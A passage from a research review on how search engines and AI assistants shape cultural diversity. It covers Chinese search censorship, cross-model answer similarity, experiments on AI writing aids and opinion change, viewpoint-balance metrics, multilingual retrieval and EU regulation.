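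Zhang compared the top 30 results from the three Chinese engines and Google about Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in December 2018. The Chinese engines showed only Chinese sources, and each favoured its own company's services. Their encyclopedias gave a one-sided account favourable to China. This was a single, unusually political case, but it shows that three competitors can give readers the same national view, at least where the law requires all of them to filter results.

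In *Search Control in China* (Jiang and Dîngă, 2014), the communication scholar Min Jiang describes something similar during the Arab Spring. Chinese search results came only from state-approved sources, which focused on the government's rescue of Chinese citizens and on China's investments, with little or nothing about the protests. Jiang concludes that search is "more local or parochial" than people imagine, for commercial as well as political reasons. Many searches are for something nearby, such as a haircut, and local advertisers pay to reach those searchers.

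Competition from a foreign search engine did not solve this problem in China. In Min Jiang's comparison of Baidu and Google results about Chinese internet events, Google offered different sources, but the Great Firewall blocked 299 of its 3,160 links and only 24 of Baidu's. A foreign company that accepts Chinese rules may not offer much more than a Chinese one. *Missing Links* (2023), Citizen Lab's comparison of eight platforms available in China, found more than 60,000 censorship rules, and Bing's rules on political subjects were broader than Baidu's.

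Providers can also become more alike without any change in their number. *Search concentration, bias, and parochialism* (Jiang, 2014) compared Baidu and Google with Jike, a search engine owned by the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*. Google favoured the Chinese Wikipedia in 2010, but in the 2011 and 2012 data it gave almost equal prominence to Baidu's encyclopedia and its Chinese rival, Hudong Baike. People in mainland China who used Google to avoid Baidu's version of a subject had become more likely to find that version there.

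State ownership does not guarantee an audience either. Jike ran into financial trouble and merged with another state engine. Its successor, ChinaSo, was the 225th most popular website in China in February 2015, while Baidu was first, according to a blog post from the Oxford Internet Institute. These were state engines in a censored market, so they are weak evidence of how a public European service would do.

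China is an extreme case because of its censorship. A national engine without censorship could reduce Western dominance and leave users free to try other engines. But a company that serves one country still has commercial reasons to favour that country's sources, so such an engine would probably do more for Jeanneney's aim than for that of Luo, Puett and Smith. Google's and Baidu's Chinese AI Overviews seem to share very few sources, but the size of the gap is uncertain. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* collected Baidu's results from Milan and counted each subdomain as a separate website, and both could have affected the overlap.

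### Whether different companies' models give the same answers

Choosing between AI assistants would do little to widen people's views if their models all gave the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how similar models' answers are, using 100 open-ended requests like those people make to chatbots, such as for a metaphor about time or a motto for a web page. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

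The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 with each other. When asked for a description of some phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang, Chai and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of training data, or that models learn from text that other models wrote, but they did not test either explanation.

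A similarity score of 0.71 between two companies' models is compatible with their answers expressing quite different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity score of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

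Some of the effect remains. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so this is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different companies' models give similar answers.

The metaphors about time are more direct evidence of agreement, because Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each one compared time to. Of 750 metaphors by 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% involved a river. The figure was 90.2% for 43 of the models from the original research. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might be nearly as repetitive. They ran a small pilot to test this but dropped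 it because they suspected that AI had written most of the supposedly human answers.

Another test suggests that the choice of model still makes some difference. For each request, Jiang, Chai and colleagues picked the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if each model's answers were quite unlike those of the others, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the choice of model made no difference.

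None of this measures what assistants tell people about Ghana or the Dalai Lama, because the requests were in English and mostly creative, and none involved search. Assistants can differ more when they look things up, as the models in the Latin American news audit did in their use of domestic sources.

### How many models are best

Even slight differences between companies' models could matter over time, because models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Peterson's simulation of knowledge collapse treated AI as a single source. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, used real models to test whether several would resist collapse better than one.

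The researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. For ten rounds, the researchers pooled the new text, divided it equally among the models again and trained them on it. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

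A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly as it trained on its own output. Sixteen models, each with only a sixteenth of the text, started badly but improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models did best. The best number of models rose over the rounds. With models nearly three times as large, it reached 16, the most Hodel and West tried. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed which number was best.

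Hodel and West suggest that several models can correct one another's errors, as scientists who disagree do. A model may learn something new from text that the model that wrote it can learn nothing from. They conclude that governments might subsidise models for specialised fields and minority communities, and limit the dominance of any one model.

A government can't use this result to decide how many AI companies to aim for. The larger models tested had 350 million adjustable numbers, while leading commercial models probably have trillions. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, not the range of claims they make. A model could predict an encyclopedia well and still leave out most views that the encyclopedia omits.

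Each model in the experiment also started with different text, which competition does not guarantee. Companies that all train on the same web may produce models with much the same gaps, so ten companies might in effect offer only two or three distinct models. And the models in the experiment benefited from variety because they kept learning from one another's output. If each country trained its own model only on that country's text, the models would differ a great deal, but someone who used only one of them would see only what that country's text covers.

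## Effects on what people believe and write

Audits record what search engines and AI assistants display, but cultural diversity would decline only if people changed. For example, Ghanaians' culture is unaffected if they skim an American page about Accra for a museum's opening hours and forget the rest.

To show a loss of cultural diversity, researchers would have to randomly assign what people see, because people who choose different sources probably differ already. They would also have to test whether people from at least two cultures become more alike. If Indians and Americans both become slightly more individualistic, they may still differ as much as before. Finally, researchers would have to measure people again weeks or months later, when they aren't using the tool. No published experiment seems to do all of this.

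### Writing with AI

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) offers the closest comparison between cultures. The researchers asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group of 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favour American culture, but the first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

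The average similarity in meaning between Indian and American texts was 0.48 out of 1 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). To see which group's writing had shifted toward the other's, the researchers compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. The suggestions moved Indian writing further toward unassisted American writing (*d* = 0.22) than they moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing (*d* = 0.12).

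That asymmetry is weak evidence of Westernisation. Both effects are small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them. Indians also took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, against 42% for Americans), which could explain part of the difference.

The emails are more convincing evidence because requests for leave don't depend on naming a dish or a festival. A program trained to tell Indian from American authors was right about 82.9% of the emails written without AI but only 60% of those written with it, where always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. The AI's suggestions therefore probably changed style as well as content. It is less clear that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indians wrote about an Indian celebrity, compared with 16 of 36 with AI, and a difference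 that small could easily be chance.

AI can also lead Americans away from their own writing style. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first without AI. For each of the other two, they could use an AI draft, which was direct for one email and full of apologies and polite hedging for the other. The table shows the change from the first email in the number of polite or indirect expressions per 100 words.

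| Writers | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| American | −0.5 | +4.9 |

People's emails changed most when the draft clashed with their usual style. This follows almost automatically, because on average 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The researchers also picked the drafts with the strongest contrast. All three models they used wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese, so an ordinary assistant would probably change a Japanese person's style less. In the emails participants wrote on their own, the Japanese were still clearly more deferential than the Americans.

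### Changes in published text

Neither experiment tested how people write after they stop using the tool. Published text covers a longer period, but it doesn't show whether a person or AI wrote each sentence. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, listed 20 words in each language that GPT-4.1-mini uses far more than journalists do. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common in news on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The AI-favoured words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. Many have similar meanings, and the model overused verbs such as "emphasise" in 24 of the languages. Journalists may have picked up these words from AI, or AI may have written some of the news.

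Scientific writing shows a similar drift. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, analysed 5.65 million English-language papers with authors in non-English-speaking countries. After ChatGPT's release, papers with signs of AI assistance became more like American papers, relative to other papers from the same countries. The effect was strongest for authors from countries whose languages differ most from English, who may now find it easier to publish. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) reports that native English speakers who use GPT also move towards its style, so the shift may be towards the way the models write rather than towards American English.

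People can use similar wording to express different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines entries to competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site. After ChatGPT appeared, competitors quickly converged on 42 as the arbitrary number that starts a random-number generator. AI tools seem to have standardised how people wrote and assembled their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they tried.

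### Opinions after a search or a chat

AI text can change people's opinions as well as their wording. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on debated topics, some with an AI summary that took a side. People who saw a summary ended up closer to its position than people who saw none, both in their attitudes and in the policies they supported. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side and also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards.

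The slant in both experiments was deliberate. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked whether a neutral AI system could also make people more one-sided. They had 115 Americans research a disputed policy, such as universal health care, with either ordinary search or a GPT-4 chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced set of documents.

| Measure | Ordinary search | Chatbot | Chatbot with source links |
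|---|---|---|---|
| Queries favouring the user's own view, minus queries against it | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Extra agreement with a new article on the user's side (5-point ratings) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Change towards a stronger version of the user's view (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary search, and afterwards they more strongly favoured the article that agreed with them. But their opinions did not harden, and their essays were no more one-sided. Some of the difference in queries may come from length, since a full sentence shows a person's view more easily than a few keywords. Query length can't explain the difference in how people judged the articles.

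In a second experiment, some people used a chatbot biased towards their own view. Their queries scored 42.9% for one-sidedness, compared with 15.6% among people who used a neutral chatbot, yet they did not rate their chatbot as significantly more biased. Their opinions hardened by 0.27 points, a borderline result. A chatbot biased against the user's view hardly changed what people asked, but their essays became somewhat more balanced.

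*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gives more reason to think that opposing views can change people's opinions. In this experiment with 83 people, 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one.

### Image results and inequality

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, measured how search results differ between countries and tested how those differences affect people. They searched Google Images for "person" in local languages through connections in 37 countries, and repeated the search three months later in 52. Searches from countries with more gender inequality tended to return more men in the first 100 images, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. Men made up about 90% of the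 people pictured in results from Hungary and Turkey, and about half in results from Iceland and Finland.

The researchers then showed 130 Americans image results for four unfamiliar trades, such as peruker (wigmaker). The results contained either mostly men, as in Turkey, or a balance of men and women, as in Iceland. Participants judged a woman more likely to do the job 58% of the time after seeing the balanced results, compared with 31% after the mostly male ones. They also chose a woman over a man for the job about 25 percentage points more often after the balanced results.

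Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest a cycle in which inequality shapes search results and the results reinforce inequality. They have good evidence that pictures influence first impressions, but they did not test anyone in Turkey or Hungary, and they used unfamiliar occupations such as peruker (wigmaker), which few people have a firm picture of. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites an earlier experiment on occupations in which image results shifted people's estimates of the share of men and women by only about 7%.

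The national pattern also suggests that results that closely match a country's own society may repeat its prejudices. Luo and colleagues have a similar fear that local results repeat the majority's view.

### Answers in different languages

Nobody seems to have given people answers to the same disputed question in different languages and then measured their opinions, but some studies cover part of the problem. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) shows that a model's stance depends on the language of the prompt. Claude was neutral in 93% of its English responses and 85% of its Chinese ones. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), Havin and Kleinman ran an experiment with 200 people entirely in Hebrew and found that AI and human arguments changed opinions to a similar extent. People also don't seem to discount foreign models. According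 to *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), a model was equally persuasive whether the researchers described it as American or Chinese.

It is therefore plausible that the language of an answer affects people's opinions, but the effect could be tiny if the answers differ only slightly. State media might have a larger effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites experiments in which state media changed how foreign audiences saw a government, but we don't yet know whether it also sways people through AI answers. Researchers could test this by showing half of a group of bilingual Belarusians an assistant's Russian answer about an election and the other half its Belarusian answer.

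### How long the effects last

Some changes fade within minutes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Before writing, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI text. On a six-point questionnaire, the people who had chatted moved towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost vanished by the next task, which they did without AI.

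The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Perspective bias is usually closer to the neutral case, since few assistants are instructed to make people's views more American. However, people may meet the same slant every day for years, and short experiments can't rule out effects from that repeated exposure. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that some effects of chatbots appear only after prolonged use.

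### Whether people resist

Sceptics can point out that people ignore or correct much of what they see. Agarwal and colleagues' participants accepted only 12% of the model's suggestions, and no Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity it offered. In Sakai and colleagues' experiment, 36% of American participants left at least one draft unopened, and some said they wanted to write what they really felt.

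People resist search results too. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) reports that 19% of users, all with strong opinions, abandoned their search, probably because the results provoked them. According to *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), early experiments suggested that biased rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more. However, in *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results* (2018), Bonart and Schaer mention criticism that these effects were exaggerated. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), a ranking's bias predicted changes in opinion only when people opened an article.

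Resisting suggestions only partly limits their influence. Indians accepted few suggestions, but those still supplied about half of their text. People also can't easily correct a slant they don't notice, and research that Rahman and colleagues cite found that warnings did not reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of using many sources. Sharma and colleagues told participants not to use other tools, and most of the other researchers tested a single page or assistant. Outside an experiment, a person might also ask a relative or watch the news, so one slanted answer probably matters less.

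A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 AI conversations about policy with deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. The conversations changed opinions in much the same way as the polls.

### From individuals to cultures

People can change in the same direction without becoming more alike. Rahman and colleagues' participants did shift in the same direction, but neither their values nor their advice became detectably more similar. For a whole culture to change, people who don't use AI would also have to be affected. Sakai and colleagues suggest that someone who receives many AI-drafted emails may come to expect that style, and Agarwal and colleagues expect AI-assisted text to enter the training data of later models, but neither team tested these ideas.

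| Link between display and culture | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI changes how people write while they use it | Shown in India, Japan and the United States |
| Slanted AI text changes opinions soon afterwards | Shown |
| Writing from different cultures becomes more alike | Shown for text written with AI, not for later writing without it |
| Answers in different languages lead readers to different opinions | Assumed |
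| Everyday exposure changes beliefs for years | Assumed |
| The changes spread to people who don't use AI | Assumed |

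## What a system should show, and the proposed remedies

Suppose someone in Buenos Aires asks a search engine who owns the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims as the Malvinas, and nine of the first ten results take Argentina's side. Auditors can count those results, but whether the imbalance is a fault depends on what a search engine is for.

### Four models of a good search engine

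Coghlan and colleagues compare search engines with four occupations. They borrowed the approach from medical ethics, where an influential paper distinguished doctors who only inform their patients from doctors who steer them. They apply their models to Covid, but a territorial dispute shows more clearly how the models differ.

| Model | What it does | Results for the Falklands question | Is a page that is nine-tenths Argentine a fault? |
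|---|---|---|---|
| Customer servant | Matches the words typed | Mostly Argentine pages for "Malvinas", mostly British ones for "Falklands" | No |
| Librarian | Infers what the searcher wants | Pages that people in Buenos Aires usually choose | Only if this searcher wanted something else |
| Journalist | Adds what people need for a basic, balanced understanding | Both countries' claims, and the islanders' vote in 2013 to stay British | Yes |
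| Teacher | Guides people to the best-founded account | Scholarly history and law, with propaganda from either side far down | Only if the pages are poor |

Most search engines today are closest to the librarian, the role Grimmelmann had in mind when he compared Google to a concierge. They act as journalists on a few sensitive subjects. In 2017, for example, Bing introduced answers with several perspectives for questions such as "is hot yoga good for you?". Luo, Puett and Smith would presumably like search engines to do this much more often. Jeanneney's committee of experts would have acted as teachers. Coghlan and colleagues expect AI answers to make the teacher the default, because a system that writes a single answer has to decide what to leave out.

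Coghlan and colleagues don't say which model is best, but they find it reasonable to want a search engine to act like a journalist in a pandemic. Their argument resembles John Stuart Mill's view that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Someone who believes a false claim about vaccines may infect other people. One-sided results about the Falklands don't put others' health at risk, so the argument gives much less support to balancing them. People who want balance there have to argue that citizens ought to know how other nations see a dispute, and under the librarian model, teaching them that isn't a search engine's job. Coghlan and colleagues also acknowledge that their outlook is Western and liberal, and people elsewhere may give individual autonomy less weight.

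### What counts as balance

Even people who want a search engine to act like a journalist can disagree about what a balanced page looks like. Suppose the engine finds 100 relevant pages, of which 90 support Britain and 10 support Argentina. The first page of ten results could follow any of these standards.

| Standard | British side | Argentine side |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the pages found | 9 | 1 |
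| In proportion to the two countries' populations | 6 | 4 |
| Equal room for each side | 5 | 5 |

Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, compare a ranking with the pages found. In their view, a ranking is fair if a page's viewpoint doesn't affect its position. One of their measures takes the share of a viewpoint in the top one, top two, top three and so on, and compares each with its share of the whole list:

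bias = (1/*Z*) Σ |share in top *i* − share in whole list| / log₂(*i* + 1)

The logarithm gives more weight to higher ranks, and *Z* scales the total so that the most lopsided order scores 1. A list of two British and two Argentine pages scores 1 if both British pages come first. It still scores 0.65 if the two sides alternate, because one of them has to come first.

This measure can detect bias in how results are ranked, but not in the web itself. If 90% of the pages found support Britain, a list in which nine out of ten results do so counts as fair. In *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard based on the ideals of deliberative democracy. They place each page on a seven-step scale from strong opposition to strong support, and record the kinds of reasons it gives, such as moral or economic ones. An ideal list is neutral on average,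 covers all seven positions equally and includes a range of reasons for each. A list containing only extreme views from both sides would fail. When the researchers applied the measure to real results from two popular search engines, they found considerable bias. But the standard gives rare views a lot of space, since strong opposition should fill a seventh of the list even if hardly anyone holds that view.

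Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) propose something close to the population standard in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They think that when people ask about opinions, the retrieved documents should match the spread of opinion in the population. But they estimate that spread from the documents, so people who write little online have little effect on the estimate. Even with perfect data, a page of ten results would have no room for the views of the roughly 3,500 people who live on the Falklands.

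### Reranking for more viewpoints

After retrieving pages, a system can reorder them to bring more viewpoints to the top. A common method picks pages one at a time and lowers the score of any page that resembles those it has already picked.

For *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected 3,208 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, with an average of 2.3 perspectives each. The best retrieval system they tested found documents for every perspective on only about 40% of the questions. Reranking helped one strong system, and so did asking GPT-4 to list possible perspectives and searching for each, but neither method helped in every setting.

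Software that avoids showing similar pages can also drop an opposing view as a repeat because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, two pages that take opposite sides may use nearly the same vocabulary. Draws and colleagues avoided this by reranking pages according to viewpoint labels, which greatly increased diversity but requires someone to label the pages.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* offers an automatic alternative. GPT-3.5 writes articles for each side of a debate. Software then finds the main way those articles differ and places real pages on a scale based on that difference. The software assigned 73% to 95% of the test articles to the correct side, depending on which model turned the text into numbers.

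Such shortcuts make the set of perspectives depend on what a language model generates. In Chen and Choi's collection, GPT-4 wrote many of the perspectives, most questions have only two perspectives, and over a third of the questions come from surveys of Americans. A scale from support for Britain to support for Argentina over the Falkland Islands has no natural place for people who think the islanders should decide for themselves. People in different cultures may also ask different questions. The English results for karma mostly gave definitions and the Vietnamese results gave advice, a difference that a scale from "for" to "against" can't capture.

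Retrieving more varied opinions also doesn't guarantee more varied authors. Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon had a language model record the opinions in each document, and some details about its author, before the system indexed it. They tested this on hotel reviews and on forums for people who sell goods online. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, to measure how far the retrieved opinions were from those in the whole collection. This distance fell by between 18% and 48%, and people preferred the new system's answers about the forums in 79% of comparisons. But the retrieved forum posts covered only 68% of the sellers' revenue bands, down from 78%. A search engine could likewise find more opinions about Ghana without finding more pages written by Ghanaians.

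Labelling results is less intrusive than reordering them because it leaves the choice to the user, although someone still has to decide what each page's stance is. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) reports an experiment with 203 people in which labels showing each result's stance, together with explanations, led people to click on a wider range of views but did not systematically change their opinions.

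Reranking mainly addresses isolation from other viewpoints. On the Falklands question, it would show people in Buenos Aires more of the British case. Jeanneney might have seen that as more foreign dominance, especially if Argentine pages did not gain as much space in the results shown in London.

### When balance misleads

Giving equal room to both sides of a factual question can misinform people, so Draws and colleagues tested their measure only on topics that science can't settle, such as atheism and school uniforms. Agrawal and colleagues explain that more evidence about a tax rate should narrow the possible answers to one, while more evidence about what shopkeepers think of the tax should reveal how much they disagree. They found that only one of 36 major tests of RAG systems measured whether a system can summarise a range of opinions. Nearly all the rest assumed a single correct answer.

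A system therefore has to decide which kind of question it has received, and cultures may disagree about that as well. In traditional Chinese medicine, for example, whether a herb lowers blood pressure is a factual question, no matter how many people believe it does, and a balanced answer could harm someone by leading them to stop taking effective medicine. But a list of clinical trials would be a poor answer to a question about what the herb means within the medical tradition.

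Equal room can be wrong for questions of value as well. Mitra (2026), in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, imagines two equally relevant articles about the American civil rights movement, one anti-racist and the other white supremacist, and calls giving them the same exposure "algorithmic bothsidism". He also opposes letting the company decide which views are acceptable, because that would make its owners the gatekeepers of public speech. He wants communities to take part in the decisions, with attention to which groups have power over others. But somebody has to speak for each community, and if the most established organisations do, the result may be the tyranny of the majority that Luo and colleagues describe.

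### Searching in more languages

Reranking can't show a page the system never retrieved. Using the same retrieval model, Chen and Choi found every perspective for 18% of questions when they searched English Wikipedia and for 40% when they searched a much larger sample of the web. They did not test other languages, but their result suggests that adding sources may help more than reordering existing ones.

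A system could translate a question into several languages, search in each one and write its answer from everything it finds. An English speaker who asked about the Falklands would then get an answer drawn from Argentine newspapers as well as British ones. This could reduce both concerns, because English speakers would see outside views and less visible countries would gain foreign readers.

The benefit of searching in more languages depends on which languages the system adds. When ChatGPT adds another language, it is often English. For a Chinese reader, this reduces isolation but increases Western dominance.

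Retrieving sources in several languages isn't enough either, because models tend to favour documents in the language of the question when sources conflict. A system could search in ten languages and still base its answer on sources in one. It could reserve room for sources in other languages, but models may answer less accurately from them. Better multilingual models should reduce this loss of accuracy.

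### Several worldviews in one answer

Developers can also ask a model to include several cultures' views in its answer. Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, put 175 open questions to eight models, such as whether countries should return artefacts taken in colonial times. GPT-4o then sorted the cultural references in the answers into eight groups: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and Others. The score measures how evenly the references fall into these groups:

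*S* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln 8

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of references in group *i*. The score is 0 if all the references belong to one group and 1 if each group has an equal share. An answer with 37 Western references and three Islamic ones would score 0.13, and an even split between two groups would score 0.33.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, average of the models | 0.13 |
| Instructions to draw on many worldviews, average of the models | 0.26 |
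| Copies of GPT-4o, each representing a culture, with another copy to combine their answers | 0.94 |

The score of 0.94 follows largely from the design. If seven copies of a model each write from the viewpoint of a different culture and another copy merges the results, the references are bound to be fairly even. The score doesn't measure whether the merged answer is accurate or useful. A low score doesn't prove Western bias, because the "Others" group includes references with no cultural content, so a purely technical answer would score 0. Among the named cultures, however, Western references did dominate the ordinary answers.

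Instructions alone helped some models much more than others, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.56. Instructions add almost nothing to the cost of an answer, while running many copies of a model costs much more. Mushtaq and colleagues tested only English questions and models that are now old, and they used GPT-4o both to judge the answers and to write the highest-scoring ones.

The method also reduces each culture to a short description. The researchers told the Islamic copy to represent values of "faith, morality, and justice" and to cite the Quran and scholars such as Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111. Many secular people in Tunis or Jakarta would not recognise themselves in that description. The researchers also counted it as a success that the merged answers were more positive about every culture. But an assistant that praises all traditions may leave out things people need to know, such as the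 Buddhist teacher Chögyam Trungpa's reputation for alcoholism.

Countries can build their own models instead. Mushtaq and colleagues tested Fanar, a model from Qatar, and found that its answers had only slightly more Islamic references than other models' answers, and that Western references still dominated. This evidence is limited because Fanar is one small model tested only in English, and it might do better in Arabic. But the result suggests that building a model locally doesn't guarantee that its answers reflect local perspectives. Regional models reduce dependence on a few American and Chinese companies. If they represent their own region well, they could also increase isolation, as China's search engines have.

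### A public European index

Since September 2022 the EU has funded work on an Open Web Index. *Designing digital sovereignty* (Ridgway, 2025) describes it as a federated index that several institutions run together under European law as a public good. Companies and researchers could build their own search engines on it without having to crawl the web or depend on Bing. An ethics group of academics and members of civil society, including Ridgway, is drawing up a "value compass" for the project.

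This remedy addresses concentration most directly. Engines that share an index can still rank pages differently, so one could favour French sources and another variety. But if many engines relied on the same index, a Ghanaian site that its crawler missed would not appear in any of them.

The index may also serve Europeans much better than others. Even within Europe, French material dominated Europeana when it opened. Mitra objects that supporters justify open search in the EU with the nationalist language of digital sovereignty, and argues that the Global South and marginalised communities need a different kind of openness. Coghlan and colleagues warn that officials could use a state-run search engine for political ends, even though governments have a duty to serve the public and no need to make a profit. An independent body could run the index to lower that risk, but it would still depend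 on public money.

### Audits by users

Experts ran most of the audits in earlier sections and decided what to look for. In a participatory audit, the people who use a system judge it by their own standards. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with 21 people recruited on a university campus in Glasgow. The participants searched English Wikipedia with two ranking programs, one that matches words and one that also matches meaning.

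Users can evidently notice problems that a relevance score does not measure. For the search "famous doctor", the program that matches meaning got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance, but participants still noticed that the doctors were mostly men and mostly European. Their concerns about search included a bias towards "Western/English culture" and the concentration of power in a few companies.

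They also missed a problem the researchers had planted. Rezk and colleagues added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for a biography of Helen Keaney, which raised it from 17th place into the top five for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants accepted the results until the researchers repeatedly urged them to look more closely. By then they trusted the program because it had given good results. People who overlook an odd biography while auditing seem unlikely to notice a missing Ghanaian newspaper during an ordinary search.

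Participatory audits are therefore better at showing which biases people care about than at finding all of them. The results also depend on who takes part, since a panel in Glasgow can't say what is missing for someone in Accra. An audit changes nothing unless the provider acts on it. When participants tried filters and an automatic fairness setting, one compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

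### What the law requires

EU law sets cultural quotas for some media. For example, video-on-demand services must offer at least 30% European works. It has no comparable rule for ranked search results or AI answers.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a duty of diversity. It requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google and Bing, to assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as harm to the freedom and pluralism of the media. Companies must also consider regional and linguistic aspects, but the law doesn't list a loss of cultural diversity as a risk. Coghlan and colleagues point out that laws like this state values in the abstract and leave it unclear how to build them into a ranking. For example, a company that wanted to protect pluralism on the Falklands question could defend showing nine British results, six or five.

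Independent auditors check each year whether companies comply, but the companies choose and pay the auditors. According to research cited by Rezk and colleagues, this encourages companies to pick auditors with convenient standards, and so to do the minimum.

The Digital Markets Act forbids large providers such as Google to rank their own services above those of rivals, which could limit Google's preference for YouTube. It wouldn't prevent an independent American website from coming first in every search about Ghana. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, but it doesn't require answers to represent several cultures either.

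Enforcement has focused on competition and transparency. The European Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. In March 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Google Search was still favouring Google's services, this time in breach of the Digital Markets Act. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging the social network X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers proper access to public data. The X case may help outside auditors, but none of the three cases was about which countries, languages or viewpoints people see.
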